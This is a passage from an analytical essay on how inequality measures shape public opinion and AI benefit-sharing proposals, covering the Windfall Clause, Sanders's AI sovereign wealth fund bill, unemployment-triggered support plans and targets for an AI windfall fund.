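Large gaps may also have little emotional effect. Jackson and Payne, in *Cognitive Barriers to Reducing Income Inequality*, gave about 350 Americans a bonus in points and showed them other people's bonuses. People's feelings about their own bonus depended more on the logarithm of the gap than on the gap itself, so each extra point mattered less as the gap grew, which Jackson and Payne call insensitivity to large numbers. Someone who thinks ratios matter rather than absolute gaps could reply that it is reasonable to care less about an extra $10,000 when incomes are very high.

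### Does accurate information change people's minds?

If people want too little redistribution because they underestimate inequality, telling them the facts should change their views. *Political Polarization, Wage Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution* (Hoy, Page and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 9,000 people in Australia, France, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The chief executive of a listed American company earns 269 times as much as the average full-time worker. American respondents thought the ratio was 18 and wanted it to be 5.

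Some respondents learned this ratio for their own country, others learned the ratio between a high and a low wage, and a control group learned neither. On average, the information had almost no effect on support for redistribution, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects.

The exception was people who placed themselves on the far right. The share who wanted more done to give poor children better opportunities, even if it meant higher taxes, rose from about 26% to 42%. A hundred experts had predicted that this group would respond least. Hoy and colleagues had planned to compare people by political views, which makes a fluke less likely. But the evidence that the far right responded more than others is weaker for questions about taxes, and the researchers can't rule out that these respondents are easily swayed by any information, including information that would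 reduce their support.

*How Elastic are Preferences for Redistribution* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result from an older American experiment with about 5,000 people. Information about inequality made them much more likely to see it as an important problem but had little effect on the policies they supported.

These results are compatible with the first experiment, in which the statistic affected the tax people chose. Those participants chose a tax for ten strangers and paid none of it themselves, so they probably had no settled opinion beforehand. People asked about national taxes may already have firm views, think about the cost to themselves or distrust the government. Changing the statistic is therefore likely to affect people's views of how unequal a country is more than their votes on taxes.

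### Publishing figures about AI's gains

Suppose a government publishes one figure each year to show how AI's gains are distributed. If growth favours the poor in the three-person example, the government could report that the richest person's share of income fell from 90% to 79%, that the Gini fell from 0.59 to 0.51, or that the gap between the richest and the poorest grew by $751,000. All three are true, but each would probably give readers a different view of how unequal the country had become. Any published indicator of AI's gains is therefore likely to influence opinion about those gains as well as describe them.

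AI companies and political parties would have an interest in which figure people see. Publishing several figures would help, although newspapers would still choose which ones to print. Settling on the figures before anyone knows which will rise would also help.

People may forecast gaps especially poorly when growth is fast. This is an inference, because Kaiser's participants forecast interest in a game rather than the effects of AI. Ignoring compounding makes little difference to a forecast when growth is 2% a year. Someone who ignores it would expect incomes to rise by 20% over ten years, when they would really rise by 22%. But at 25% a year, incomes grow tenfold in a little over ten years, and the same person would expect them to grow only about 3.6 times. With proportional growth in the three-person example, they would expect the gap between the richest and the poorest to reach about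 $350,000, when it would really reach $990,000.

People could correct such mistakes as new figures came out each year. The mistakes are riskier if people have to approve a rule for sharing AI's gains long before the growth happens, particularly if the rule is hard to change.

### How much should these judgements count?

One reason to give people's preferences about redistribution little weight is that they depend on details that should not matter. The incomes in the American experiment were the same whichever statistic appeared beside them. If a person's view of a fair tax changes with the label on a chart, it is poor evidence about which measure of inequality is right.

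Gimpelson and Treisman's *Misperceiving Inequality* (2015) found in large surveys from many countries that ordinary people also had little idea how high inequality was, how it was changing or where they stood in the distribution. In a review, Hauser and Norton (2017) conclude that support for redistribution depends on how much inequality people think there is, not how much there is. Even if people were well informed and consistent, a majority could still be wrong about what justice requires.

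Ignoring the public would not solve the problem, because experts also saw less inequality when they read the Gini, and philosophers' examples also have to describe incomes in some way. No description is obviously neutral. The top share may alarm people too much, or the Gini may reassure them too much, and the experiments can't establish which.

Public opinion also matters apart from its accuracy, because a fund that distributes AI's gains on behalf of citizens needs their support to last. People find it hard to support a rule based on a number that few of them understand. If a government announces that inequality has fallen and many readers wrongly take this to mean that the gap in money has narrowed, it has misled them, even if its calculation is correct.

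Some judgements deserve more weight than others. John Rawls thought moral theories should be tested against considered judgements, which people make when they are calm, informed and have no stake in the answer. Some of the Polish students Jancewicz interviewed changed their answers once they saw all the lists together. A panel of citizens could get closer to considered judgements by seeing the same AI scenario described as shares, gaps and the income of the poorest person, and discussing it before they answered.

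Their conclusions would still not prove that ratios matter more than gaps, or the reverse. Public opinion is a better guide to whether people will understand and accept a measure than to whether it captures what is unjust about inequality.

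## Which measures do AI benefit-sharing proposals already rely on?

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI don't mention the Gini coefficient or any other measure of inequality. But they still have to specify when payments start, how large they are and who receives them, and these decisions often amount to choosing a measure. For example, a payment set at a fixed share of profits keeps up with them, while one that covers basic needs may fall far behind.

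### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the best-known early proposal in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of the portion above 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration.

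When the proposal was written, only the Saudi state oil company Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output. The table shows what a company would owe if world output were $120 trillion a year, roughly its current size.

| Profits as a share of world output | Profits | Payment | Payment as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
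| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

The trigger works like a relative measure, because a company stays in the same bracket if its profits and the world economy both grow tenfold. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fixed sum instead, but point out that profits that look like a windfall today might seem modest in a much larger economy.

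The Windfall Clause's trigger depends on a company's profits, not on inequality between people. One company with profits of 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would together owe only 0.08%, a twentieth as much, even if the same people owned all ten and were just as rich. The Clause would do little about concentrated wealth if several AI companies shared the market.

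### What the money would be for

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which distribution to aim for. They want to share a windfall because many people think extreme inequality is bad in itself, because an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than a rich one, and because great wealth brings political power. As earlier sections explained, these reasons don't all support the same measure. Their broadest suggestion is to do as much good as possible with each dollar, though they accept that people disagree about what is good.

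O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to spend the money. In one, a panel of experts would fund whichever projects raise human welfare most, which is close to a utilitarian target. Most of the money would probably go to the poorest countries, where it buys the most. People elsewhere might object to getting nothing, so they suggest the Clause could guarantee every country some money, possibly in proportion to its population.

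Another sketch is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, in effect an equal global dividend. The last would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, the first two of which, ending poverty and ending hunger, are sufficientarian.

The choice between these sketches matters a great deal. Sahoo and colleagues put the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty at about 0.3% of world output a year. Under the illustrative brackets, a single company would owe that much once its profits reached about 2.5% of world output. Divided equally among all 8.2 billion people, the same money would come to about $44 each, which would raise the income of the poorest person in the three-person example by 4%.

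O'Keefe and colleagues oppose spending the whole windfall on cash payments to everyone. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which rates some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, as better value than cash. A fund with an income target could easily overlook these programmes. Preventing malaria may do a poor family more good than a cash payment, but if it doesn't change the family's measured income, only the cash payment would affect the Gini coefficient.

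### Would the Clause discourage investment?

A company that has to give away part of its profits has less reason to invest. Suppose a new data centre would earn 12% a year and investors want at least 8%. The company would build it if it owed 20% of its extra profits, because it would keep 9.6%, but not if it owed 50%, which would leave it 6%. Ordinary taxes, which this example leaves out, would lower both figures.

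O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so unlikely that the promise hardly affects what a company is worth today. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they calculate that the promise would cost about $650 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

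This reply works well for the decision to sign but less well for what happens later, because a company that already earns a windfall, however unlikely that once seemed, faces the higher rate on every new project. By the same calculation, companies would have to sign early, since the promise would cost about $1.4 trillion if a windfall were five years away and had a 50% chance of happening.

Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed, putting the more generous ones at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest that companies could give away shares instead of cash, and sell investors new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. They also expect the rules would need to let companies reinvest their profits prudently without penalty. They concede that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating bad incentives.

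How much this objection matters depends on the target. If the Clause slowed everyone's income growth by the same proportion, the loss would not affect the Gini, but someone who wanted to raise the poorest person's income would have to count the loss against whatever the Clause paid out.

### Sharing before the windfall

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning think the Clause would start too late. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, they argue that a company with profits above 1% of world output would be powerful enough to overturn or ignore its promise. They also expect that governments would break up, regulate or even nationalise the company before its profits reached that level. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and it was still split up.

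These two predictions don't fit together well, because a company that could ignore its contracts would also be hard to break up. But if either came true, the Clause would pay out less than promised.

A company with profits worth 10% of world output would have to give away about 1.8% of world output, or 18% of its profits. Huang and Manning mistakenly say it would give away only about 1.8% of its profits, and part of their argument relies on that figure. The company would still keep more than four-fifths of its profits, though, so their worry about its power still applies.

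Huang and Manning prefer predistribution, which means giving people ownership, skills and access to AI before large inequalities appear. Their suggestions include widening ownership of AI companies, sharing computing power between countries, making new models available in more languages, and investing more in internet access, which over a billion people lack. They describe the aim as equality of opportunity and accept that redistribution may still be necessary.

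Access to AI, like income, can be measured in several ways. Counting the people who can use an AI model is like counting the people above a poverty line, since each person either has access or doesn't. This count may be enough for a cheap service such as medical advice. For computing power, the amount also matters. Suppose a rich country has 100 units and a poor country has 1, and both amounts then increase tenfold. The poor country can do far more for its own hospitals and schools. But its share of the total is unchanged, so it may be no better able to compete with the rich country to sell AI services, and the gap has grown from 99 units to 990.

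A plan to share computing power has to specify whether it aims for a minimum for each country, a larger share for poor countries, or a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. Sharing access also doesn't share profits, since people everywhere could use the same AI model while a few shareholders received all the income from it.

The Windfall Trust is a nonprofit with the same name as the worldwide trust in O'Keefe and colleagues' sketch. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of proposals for responding to AI's economic effects, and says that the organisation wants to help countries write their own plans. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the founder, lists job losses, concentrated wealth and falling tax revenue among the organisation's concerns. The trust's stated mission is to make sure that AI's benefits are "broadly shared". That doesn't commit it to a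 particular measure, because people who favour ratios, gaps or a minimum could all support the mission.

### Public ownership of AI companies

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced a bill that would move half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments owned by the government. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values the fund at about $7 trillion at current share prices. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, enough to give every American just over $1,000.

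The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says a company would have to hand over the stock once its annual AI sales reached $200 million. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would owe nothing until its profits passed about $120 billion. The threshold in Sanders's bill is a fixed sum, so as the economy grows, it would apply to companies that are smaller and smaller relative to the economy.

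The bill combines several ideas about fair distribution. The public's half of the stock is a relative claim, because its value rises and falls with the companies. The cash payments would be an equal dividend if everyone received the same amount. Sanders hopes the fund will eventually secure a "decent and dignified standard of living" for everyone, which is a sufficientarian aim. The bill also allows some of the money to go to health care, education and housing. These ideas can conflict. If AI share prices halved, the payment would drop to about $500 a person regardless of need.

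The effect of public ownership on inequality also depends on whether we measure ratios or gaps. Suppose incomes in the three-person example all grow by the same proportion, and the richest person's gain of $900,000 a year comes entirely from AI shares. If a public fund owned half of those shares and divided the income from them equally among the three people, they would have $160,000, $250,000 and $700,000.

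| Public stake in the AI shares | Incomes (thousand dollars) | Gini | Absolute Gini (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.59 | 220 |
| 1% | 13, 103, 994 | 0.59 | 218 |
| 50% | 160, 250, 700 | 0.32 | 120 |
| 99% | 307, 397, 406 | 0.06 | 22 |

Before the growth, the Gini was 0.59 and the absolute Gini was $22,000. Measured by the Gini, any public stake therefore leaves incomes more equal than they were at the start, but measured by the absolute Gini, they are less equal unless the public owns at least 99% of the shares. A 1% stake barely affects either measure, but it raises the poorest person's income by 30%, which a prioritarian would consider a large improvement.

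The annual payout could also shrink the public's stake. If the AI companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to cover the payout, unless the government found the money elsewhere. After ten years of such sales, the public would own about 30% of the companies instead of 50%.

In a June 2026 survey that Schena (2026) describes, about seven in ten Americans thought the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. The question didn't cover how to divide the income from that stock. Respondents could have agreed because they wanted an equal dividend, better public services or less power for billionaires, so the result is evidence of support for public ownership but not for any measure of inequality.

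OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The Decoder reports that it would invest in the broader economy as well as in AI companies. Sanders's fund would hold only AI businesses. This difference could matter if most of the profits go to companies that use AI rather than those that build it. But as the table shows, giving every citizen a stake does little to reduce inequality if the stake is small.

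President Trump has shown interest in the idea too. Prospect reports that he planned to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Vice President JD Vance said Trump supports a public stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Politicians who disagree about most kinds of redistribution can apparently support public ownership, perhaps because it doesn't specify how equal incomes should be.

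### Payments that depend on unemployment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, links its proposals to the US unemployment rate. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes three levels of disruption, which begin at 5% unemployment, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The rate was 4.3% when the company published the plan, according to the Associated Press (2026).

At around 5%, Anthropic would give every child an investment account at birth, subsidise training, and offer wage insurance, which typically covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and help people meet their basic needs. Beyond that, it suggests governments might need a basic income, public investment funds or other ways of sharing ownership, though it is less certain what would work. In an essay of the same name, Anthropic's chief executive,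 Dario Amodei, suggests paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising taxes on capital gains, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports.

Most of this support depends on how a person's income compares with their own past income or a minimum, not with the incomes of the rich. Wage insurance helps a worker whose pay falls, but does nothing about an owner whose income rises a hundredfold. That is reasonable for protecting people from losses but less suitable for sharing gains, because AI could make a few people vastly richer without putting anyone else out of work.

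The unemployment rate can also miss the losses it is supposed to detect, because it counts only people who are looking for a job and can't find one. Growiec and colleagues note that some people may be willing to work for any wage, so labour's share of income could collapse without much unemployment. The rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in the United States during the financial crisis, reaching 10% in 2009. A trigger based on wages or the labour share would fit the problem better, although the labour share is hard to define.

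### Control over capital

Proposals that produce the same incomes can still differ in who controls the capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much of this control they give citizens. Donations from the rich give citizens none. With a basic income, citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and with universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares themselves. The most extreme option would give each citizen some machinery and a switch to turn it off, so people could withdraw their capital as striking workers withdraw their labour.

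Trammell and Ho leave out how much of national output the state redistributes, so their ordering doesn't depend on how equal incomes are. The ordering matters most to people who worry about power, because owners might stop supporting payments to anyone whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho consider this fear plausible but possibly too fatalistic, since rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people who don't work.

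The Windfall Clause gives the public very little control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it distributes profits but leaves AI in private hands. Even if companies paid in shares, those shares would carry no votes.

Governments could also provide universal basic services instead of money, supplying necessities such as food and housing for free. This policy is sufficientarian because it covers particular needs. Public funds already take both approaches. Alaska's fund pays residents an equal dividend, $1,000 each in 2025, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

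### Who is left out

Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, and Anthropic's plan depends on American unemployment. OpenAI's paper is also mostly about the United States, although The Decoder notes that it calls for ultimately global solutions. Plans like these could reduce inequality within one country without changing inequality between countries. Sanders's bill might even increase it slightly, because foreign shareholders would lose half their stock in American AI companies and the income would go to Americans.

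The $350 billion a year that Sanders's fund would pay out is about 0.3% of world output, roughly what Sahoo and colleagues think it would cost to nearly end extreme poverty. But if every country copied the plan, those with no large AI companies would have little to put in their funds. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly expect that taxes would mostly redistribute a windfall within the wealthiest nations, which is one of their main reasons for proposing that companies promise to share it globally. If everyone has a claim to AI's benefits, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh believe, then the national plans have a serious gap, because they would share little with people outside the wealthiest countries.

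### How an economic model settles the question

Economists have to choose a measure before they can say which of these policies works best. Growiec and colleagues use relative measures, which they call "scale-free". For incomes, they divide each person's income by the average and take the variance of the results, which is the square of the coefficient of variation.

They then split this variance according to where income comes from. Their formula has separate terms for capital, human work and AI software, but a version with only capital and wages shows how it works:

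*V* = *s*² × *V*(capital) + (1 − *s*)² × *V*(wages) + 2*s*(1 − *s*) × *C*

Here *s* is the share of income that comes from capital. *V*(capital) and *V*(wages) measure how unequally people receive each kind of income, again after dividing by its average. *C* is the covariance between the two, which is positive if people with high wages also tend to have high capital income.

Suppose that *V*(capital) is 4, *V*(wages) is 0.5 and *C* is zero. If 40% of income comes from capital, *V* is 0.16 × 4 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.82. If the share from capital rises to 90%, *V* is about 3.2, and if machines do all the work, it is 4. Inequality rises even though nobody's position among owners or workers has changed.

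Without new policies, Growiec and colleagues expect inequality within each kind of income to stay constant, because they assume that everyone's capital grows at the same rate. In their forecast, the growth of large fortunes therefore raises measured inequality only if capital's share of total income also rises.

The formula also explains why they favour shared capital. Once wages have disappeared, income inequality depends only on how capital is distributed. If half the capital were divided equally among everyone and the present owners kept the rest, each person's distance from the average would halve. The variance would fall to a quarter, from 4 to 1, because it is calculated from the squares of those distances. A 50% tax on capital income, paid out equally, would have the same effect on incomes, but owners would have more reason to evade it.

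A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, would do much less in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become plentiful while chips and robots stay scarce. The owners of the scarce hardware would then receive nearly all the income, so a token tax would raise very little.

An absolute measure would make shared capital look much less successful. Suppose all income in an economy comes from capital, and the economy grows tenfold while the state shares out half of the capital equally. Income gaps, measured in money, would be half as large as without the policy, but five times as large as before the growth. Growiec and colleagues' measure would fall by three-quarters over the same period. They acknowledge that other measures might give different results, but the ones they mention, the Gini and top shares, are also relative.

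The choice between relative and absolute measures affects their forecasts more than their ranking of policies. When two policies lead to the same total income, the one that shares more of the capital usually produces a more equal result by either measure. But their prediction that inequality would fall back towards its earlier level if AI remained a tool holds only for relative measures, because gaps in money would keep growing with the economy.

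National figures also leave out profits that go to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues point out that this can even make a country look more equal while its residents receive less in total. This is a strong reason not to judge a national policy by a relative measure alone.

The table lists the main proposals with the measure or principle that fits each one best.

| Proposal | What starts it | Size | Who benefits | Closest measure or principle |
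|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Up to half of extra profits | Probably people worldwide | Relative trigger, with no fixed target |
| Shared access and computing power | No trigger, since sharing comes first | Depends on what countries share | People and countries with little access | Equal opportunity |
| Sanders's fund | $200 million a year in AI sales | About $7 trillion | Americans | Equal dividend and a decent minimum |
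| OpenAI's fund | Creation of the fund | Depends on its investments | Every citizen | Wider ownership |
| Anthropic's plan | Unemployment of 5%, 10% or a record level | Grows with unemployment | American workers, then the wider public | Past income and a minimum |
| Universal basic capital | Transfer of capital to the public | Depends on the share transferred | Everyone in the group covered | Relative measures of income and wealth |

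## What target should an AI windfall fund be given?

Most benefit-sharing proposals specify where the money would come from but not what it should achieve. Suppose a fund receives $1 trillion a year from AI profits, a little under 1% of world output. Its managers need a target to decide who gets the money, and someone needs that target later to check whether they spent it well.

### What a target has to specify

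A target has to define whose incomes count. The fund would pay about $122 a year each if shared equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, or about $2,900 if shared only among Americans. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that everyone has a claim to benefit, the fund has to include people in every country. Global sharing may also be more popular than politicians assume. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo et al., 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 73.5% of respondents in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5% of rich countries' GDP to governments in poor ones. Support in a survey doesn't guarantee spending, though, and actual aid has fallen sharply since 2023.

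A global target can apply to the world as a whole or to each country separately. To reduce extreme poverty to 1% of the world's people, no country has to cut its rate below 1.6%, because some countries already have almost no extreme poverty. Getting every country down to 1% costs more, but a fund that only has to meet a world average could leave out the countries where poor people are hardest to reach.

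The target also needs a definition of income or wealth. Growiec and colleagues cite a US Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The experiment on statistics and taxes described earlier used 0.59 for American income before taxes, so the gap between two definitions of income can be larger than the effect most policies would have on either. The definition can also change the direction of the trend. In South Africa, according to UNU-WIDER's *Is global inequality rising or falling?*, inequality in what households own seems to have fallen while income inequality rose.

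Some benefits do not show up as income. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the three-point seat belt, which a Volvo engineer invented in 1959 and Volvo let other manufacturers use for free. It has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. If an AI company gave away a medical model in the same way, the benefit would not count toward an income target. A fund that pays for access to technology as well as giving out cash therefore needs a second measure, such as child deaths.

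Price changes can also widen inequality when money incomes stay the same. Suppose a poor person has $10,000 a year and a rich person $100,000, and AI halves the price of services that take up a tenth of the poor person's spending and half of the rich person's. The poor person's usual purchases now cost 95% of what they did before, and the rich person's cost 75%. The rich person can therefore buy nearly 13 times as much as the poor person, up from 10 times. Whoever adjusts for prices also has some power over the result. When the World Bank replaced its $2.15 poverty line with the $3 line, about 125 million more people counted as extremely poor, partly because the Bank had raised the real standard of living that the line represents.

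The last choice is the period over which the target is measured. UNU-WIDER reports that the incomes of individual Mexicans converged over time, even in years when snapshots, which don't follow the same people, showed inequality rising. A target that applies every year also needs money every year, and AI profits may arrive late. In the version of Jackson and Kanik's model where one company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces, so a tax on those profits can't cover the losses until later. A fund financed by AI profits might have to borrow at the start, or accept a target that it can meet only after some years.

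### Two ways to share $1 trillion

If a dollar buys the same everywhere, the equal payment of $122 a year adds about 17% to an income of $2 a day and 0.3% to an income of $100 a day. The person living on $2 a day then has $2.33 and is still extremely poor.

The fund could instead begin with extreme poverty. Sahoo and colleagues now estimate that cutting the world's extreme poverty rate to 1% would cost $304 billion a year, using the poverty line of $2.15 a day. In the 34 countries they studied, using the $3 line raised the cost by 64%. If the same holds worldwide, reaching 1% at the $3 line would cost about $500 billion, half of the fund. The other half would still be enough to pay everyone about $61.

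| | Gain to someone on $2 a day | Gain to someone on $100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to everyone | $122 (17%) | $122 (0.3%) |
| Extreme poverty first, then equal payments | $426 (58%) | $61 (0.2%) |

The table assumes that the programme brings the poorer person exactly to $3 a day, which real programmes do only approximately. Because both plans distribute the same total, the second would be more equal by both the Gini and the absolute Gini, and sufficientarians and prioritarians would prefer it too. How to distribute the first half-trillion dollars is therefore much less controversial than the disputes between these views suggest.

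The fund has to be aimed at poor people, because paying everyone in the 34 countries $2.15 a day would cost about $1.1 trillion, more than the whole fund.

### Filling from the bottom

Prioritarians would go further than a poverty line. Suppose the fund has 10 thousand dollars for the three people at the start of the example, whose incomes are 1, 10 and 100 thousand. The poorest person gets the first 9 thousand, which brings them level with the middle person, and the two share the last thousand. Incomes end up at 10.5, 10.5 and 100 thousand.

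Every prioritarian would give each dollar to whoever is poorest at that point, provided that no money is lost and an extra dollar affects people with the same income equally. A dollar does more good when it goes to the poorer of two people, however slight the extra priority that person gets. An inequality aversion of 0.1 therefore leads to the same payments as an aversion of 10.

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved a similar result about the poverty formula with the adjustable exponent *α*. When *α* is above 1, the best policy raises the poorest until they catch up with the next poorest, then raises both groups together, and so on. When *α* is below 1, as in the headcount, the best policy lifts the richest of the poor over the poverty line first. When *α* is exactly 1, the formula gives the poverty gap, and any way of dividing the money among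 poor people works equally well, as long as nobody receives more than they need to reach the line.

This proof assumes the managers know everybody's income. In poor countries they don't, because household surveys typically reach between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Programmes usually estimate how poor a family is from things officials can check, such as what its house is made of. Sahoo and colleagues trained algorithms to set payments from such information and tested the payments on families whose consumption the surveys had recorded.

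With this rougher information, a policy designed to shrink the poverty gap cut the headcount at least as cheaply as one designed to cut the headcount. One reason is that targeting the headcount requires estimating how many people are just below the line, which is statistically harder. A fund can therefore report its progress as a headcount, which people understand, without making the headcount its target.

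The poverty-gap policy also did almost as well by a prioritarian standard. Sahoo and colleagues compared it with a policy that maximised the average logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to an aversion of 1, and it scored only 1% lower. The families most likely to be below the line are mostly the ones that standard weights most heavily. The study tested only one level of aversion, but for the poorest families, the choice between guaranteeing a minimum and giving priority to the worse off seems to matter less than the quality of the data.

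### When money gets lost on the way

How much priority poorer people get starts to matter when some money is lost in helping them. In his leaky-bucket thought experiment, the economist Arthur Okun imagined taking $4,000 from the average rich family. This would give the average poor family a little under $1,000, because there are more poor families. Some of the money would leak away through administration and weaker incentives to work. According to The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment*, he would have accepted a leak of up to 60%. If the givers were ten times as rich as the receivers, that implies an inequality aversion of only about 0.4.

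A windfall fund hands out new money, but more of that money can still be lost on the way to some people than to others. Suppose the fund again has $10,000. Only 20 cents of each dollar sent to the poorest person in the example arrives, while the middle person receives every dollar sent.

| Inequality aversion (*ε*) | Sent to the poorest | Sent to the middle person | Final incomes (thousand dollars) |
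|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 1, 20, 100 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5, 12.5, 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 3, 10, 100 |

People who agreed completely when transfers were free now disagree. Using the poverty gap, with a line at 20 thousand dollars, leads to the harshest result. The poorest person gets nothing, because a dollar sent to them reduces the shortfall by only 20 cents, while a dollar sent to the middle person reduces it by a full dollar.

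Across the 34 countries together, cutting the poverty rate to 1% costs 4.0 times the shortfall it removes. In individual countries, the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 14.7, and it tends to be highest where few people are poor, because poor people are harder to find there. A fund designed to achieve the largest fall in the world's poverty gap would neglect poor people in the high-ratio countries. Sahoo and colleagues avoid this by setting the same 1% goal for every country.

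The extra money carries some poor families past the line and reaches others who were already above it. A prioritarian gives those gains some weight, so the extra spending is not entirely a loss. Simpler programmes waste more. Paying one fixed amount to everyone eligible costs 39% more than tailoring the amounts, and choosing recipients by region alone costs 45% more. *Designing Fiscal Redistribution* (Coady and Le, 2020) points out that targeting creates social and political problems as well as administrative costs, so a fund might reasonably pay extra for a simple rule.

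Cash transfers sometimes add more to an economy than the amount given. In an experiment in rural Kenya that Sahoo and colleagues cite, village economies grew by $2.50 for every dollar of cash that came in. Families who were somewhat less poor gained slightly more from this growth, so dividing the cost of ending poverty by 2.5 would be too optimistic.

### Meeting the target and failing anyway

A fund also needs a way to judge progress over the years, as the economy changes around it. Simple targets for this are easy to write and easy to satisfy badly. In the three-person example, each of these outcomes meets its target:

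| Target | Incomes that meet it (thousand dollars) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Gini must not rise | 0.5, 200, 800 | The poorest person's income halved |
| The gap between richest and poorest must not widen | 0.5, 5, 50 | Everyone's income halved |
| Nobody may have less than 20 | 20, 20, 1,070 | The richest person has 96% of all income |
| The top person's share may not exceed 50% | 1, 554, 555 | The poorest person gained nothing |

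In the first row, the Gini even falls, from 0.59 to 0.53. With three people, it depends only on the total and the gap between the richest and the poorest, so the middle person's gains can offset the effect of the poorest person's loss on the Gini.

Some good outcomes also fail the gap target. To keep the gap constant, the poorest person's income would have to grow at 100 times the rate of the richest person's. Real countries are less extreme but still far from meeting such a target. In the United Kingdom, incomes in the bottom 40% would have to grow 4.1 times as fast as those in the top 20% to stop the gap widening, according to IIED's *How serious are the SDGs about tackling inequality?*.

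Some sufficientarians would deny that anything went wrong in the third row, but that is harder to maintain when the minimum is low. An essay on the development blog GlobalDev argues that even at $6.85 a day, more than twice the extreme poverty line, "every little bit still counts a lot", and proposes $21.50 a day as an upper line. A fund that stopped at $3 would stop while extra money could still do a great deal of good.

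### Faster growth for the bottom 40%

Governments have already agreed on one target for inequality. Target 10.1 of the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals is for the incomes of the poorest 40% in each country to grow faster than the national average by 2030. Meeting this target guarantees little, as the example of a five-person economy shows.

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest | Gini |
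|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 9 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.40 |
| After | 0.5 | 20.5 | 25 | 34 | 120 | 0.51 |

Total income doubles, and the combined income of the bottom two people rises from 10 to 21, so the target is met. Yet the poorest person's income halves, while the richest person's triples.

Critics noticed the problem at the top before the UN adopted the goal. Global Policy Journal's *Top Incomes Drive Inequality* warned that the bottom 40% and the top 10% could both gain share at the expense of the middle, although this is fairly uncommon. It also pointed out that any margin over the average is enough to meet the goal, so a rise of 0.01% in the bottom group's share of income would count as success. The article preferred a target for the Palma ratio. In the table, that ratio would reflect the richest person's gain but not the poorest person's loss, because it also combines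 the bottom 40%.

The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* finds that nearly 60% of the 112 countries with usable surveys since 2015 met the target. But most low-income countries, where people most need the growth, fell short.

### The World Bank's Prosperity Gap

The World Bank used to track the growth of the bottom 40% itself and has since replaced it with a measure called the Prosperity Gap. This is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a fixed standard:

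*PG* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*/*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is a person's daily income and *z* is the standard, currently $28 a day. Someone on $14 a day counts as 2 and someone on $7 counts as 4. The world's Prosperity Gap is 4.5 in 2026, down from almost 13 in 1981, according to the World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction*.

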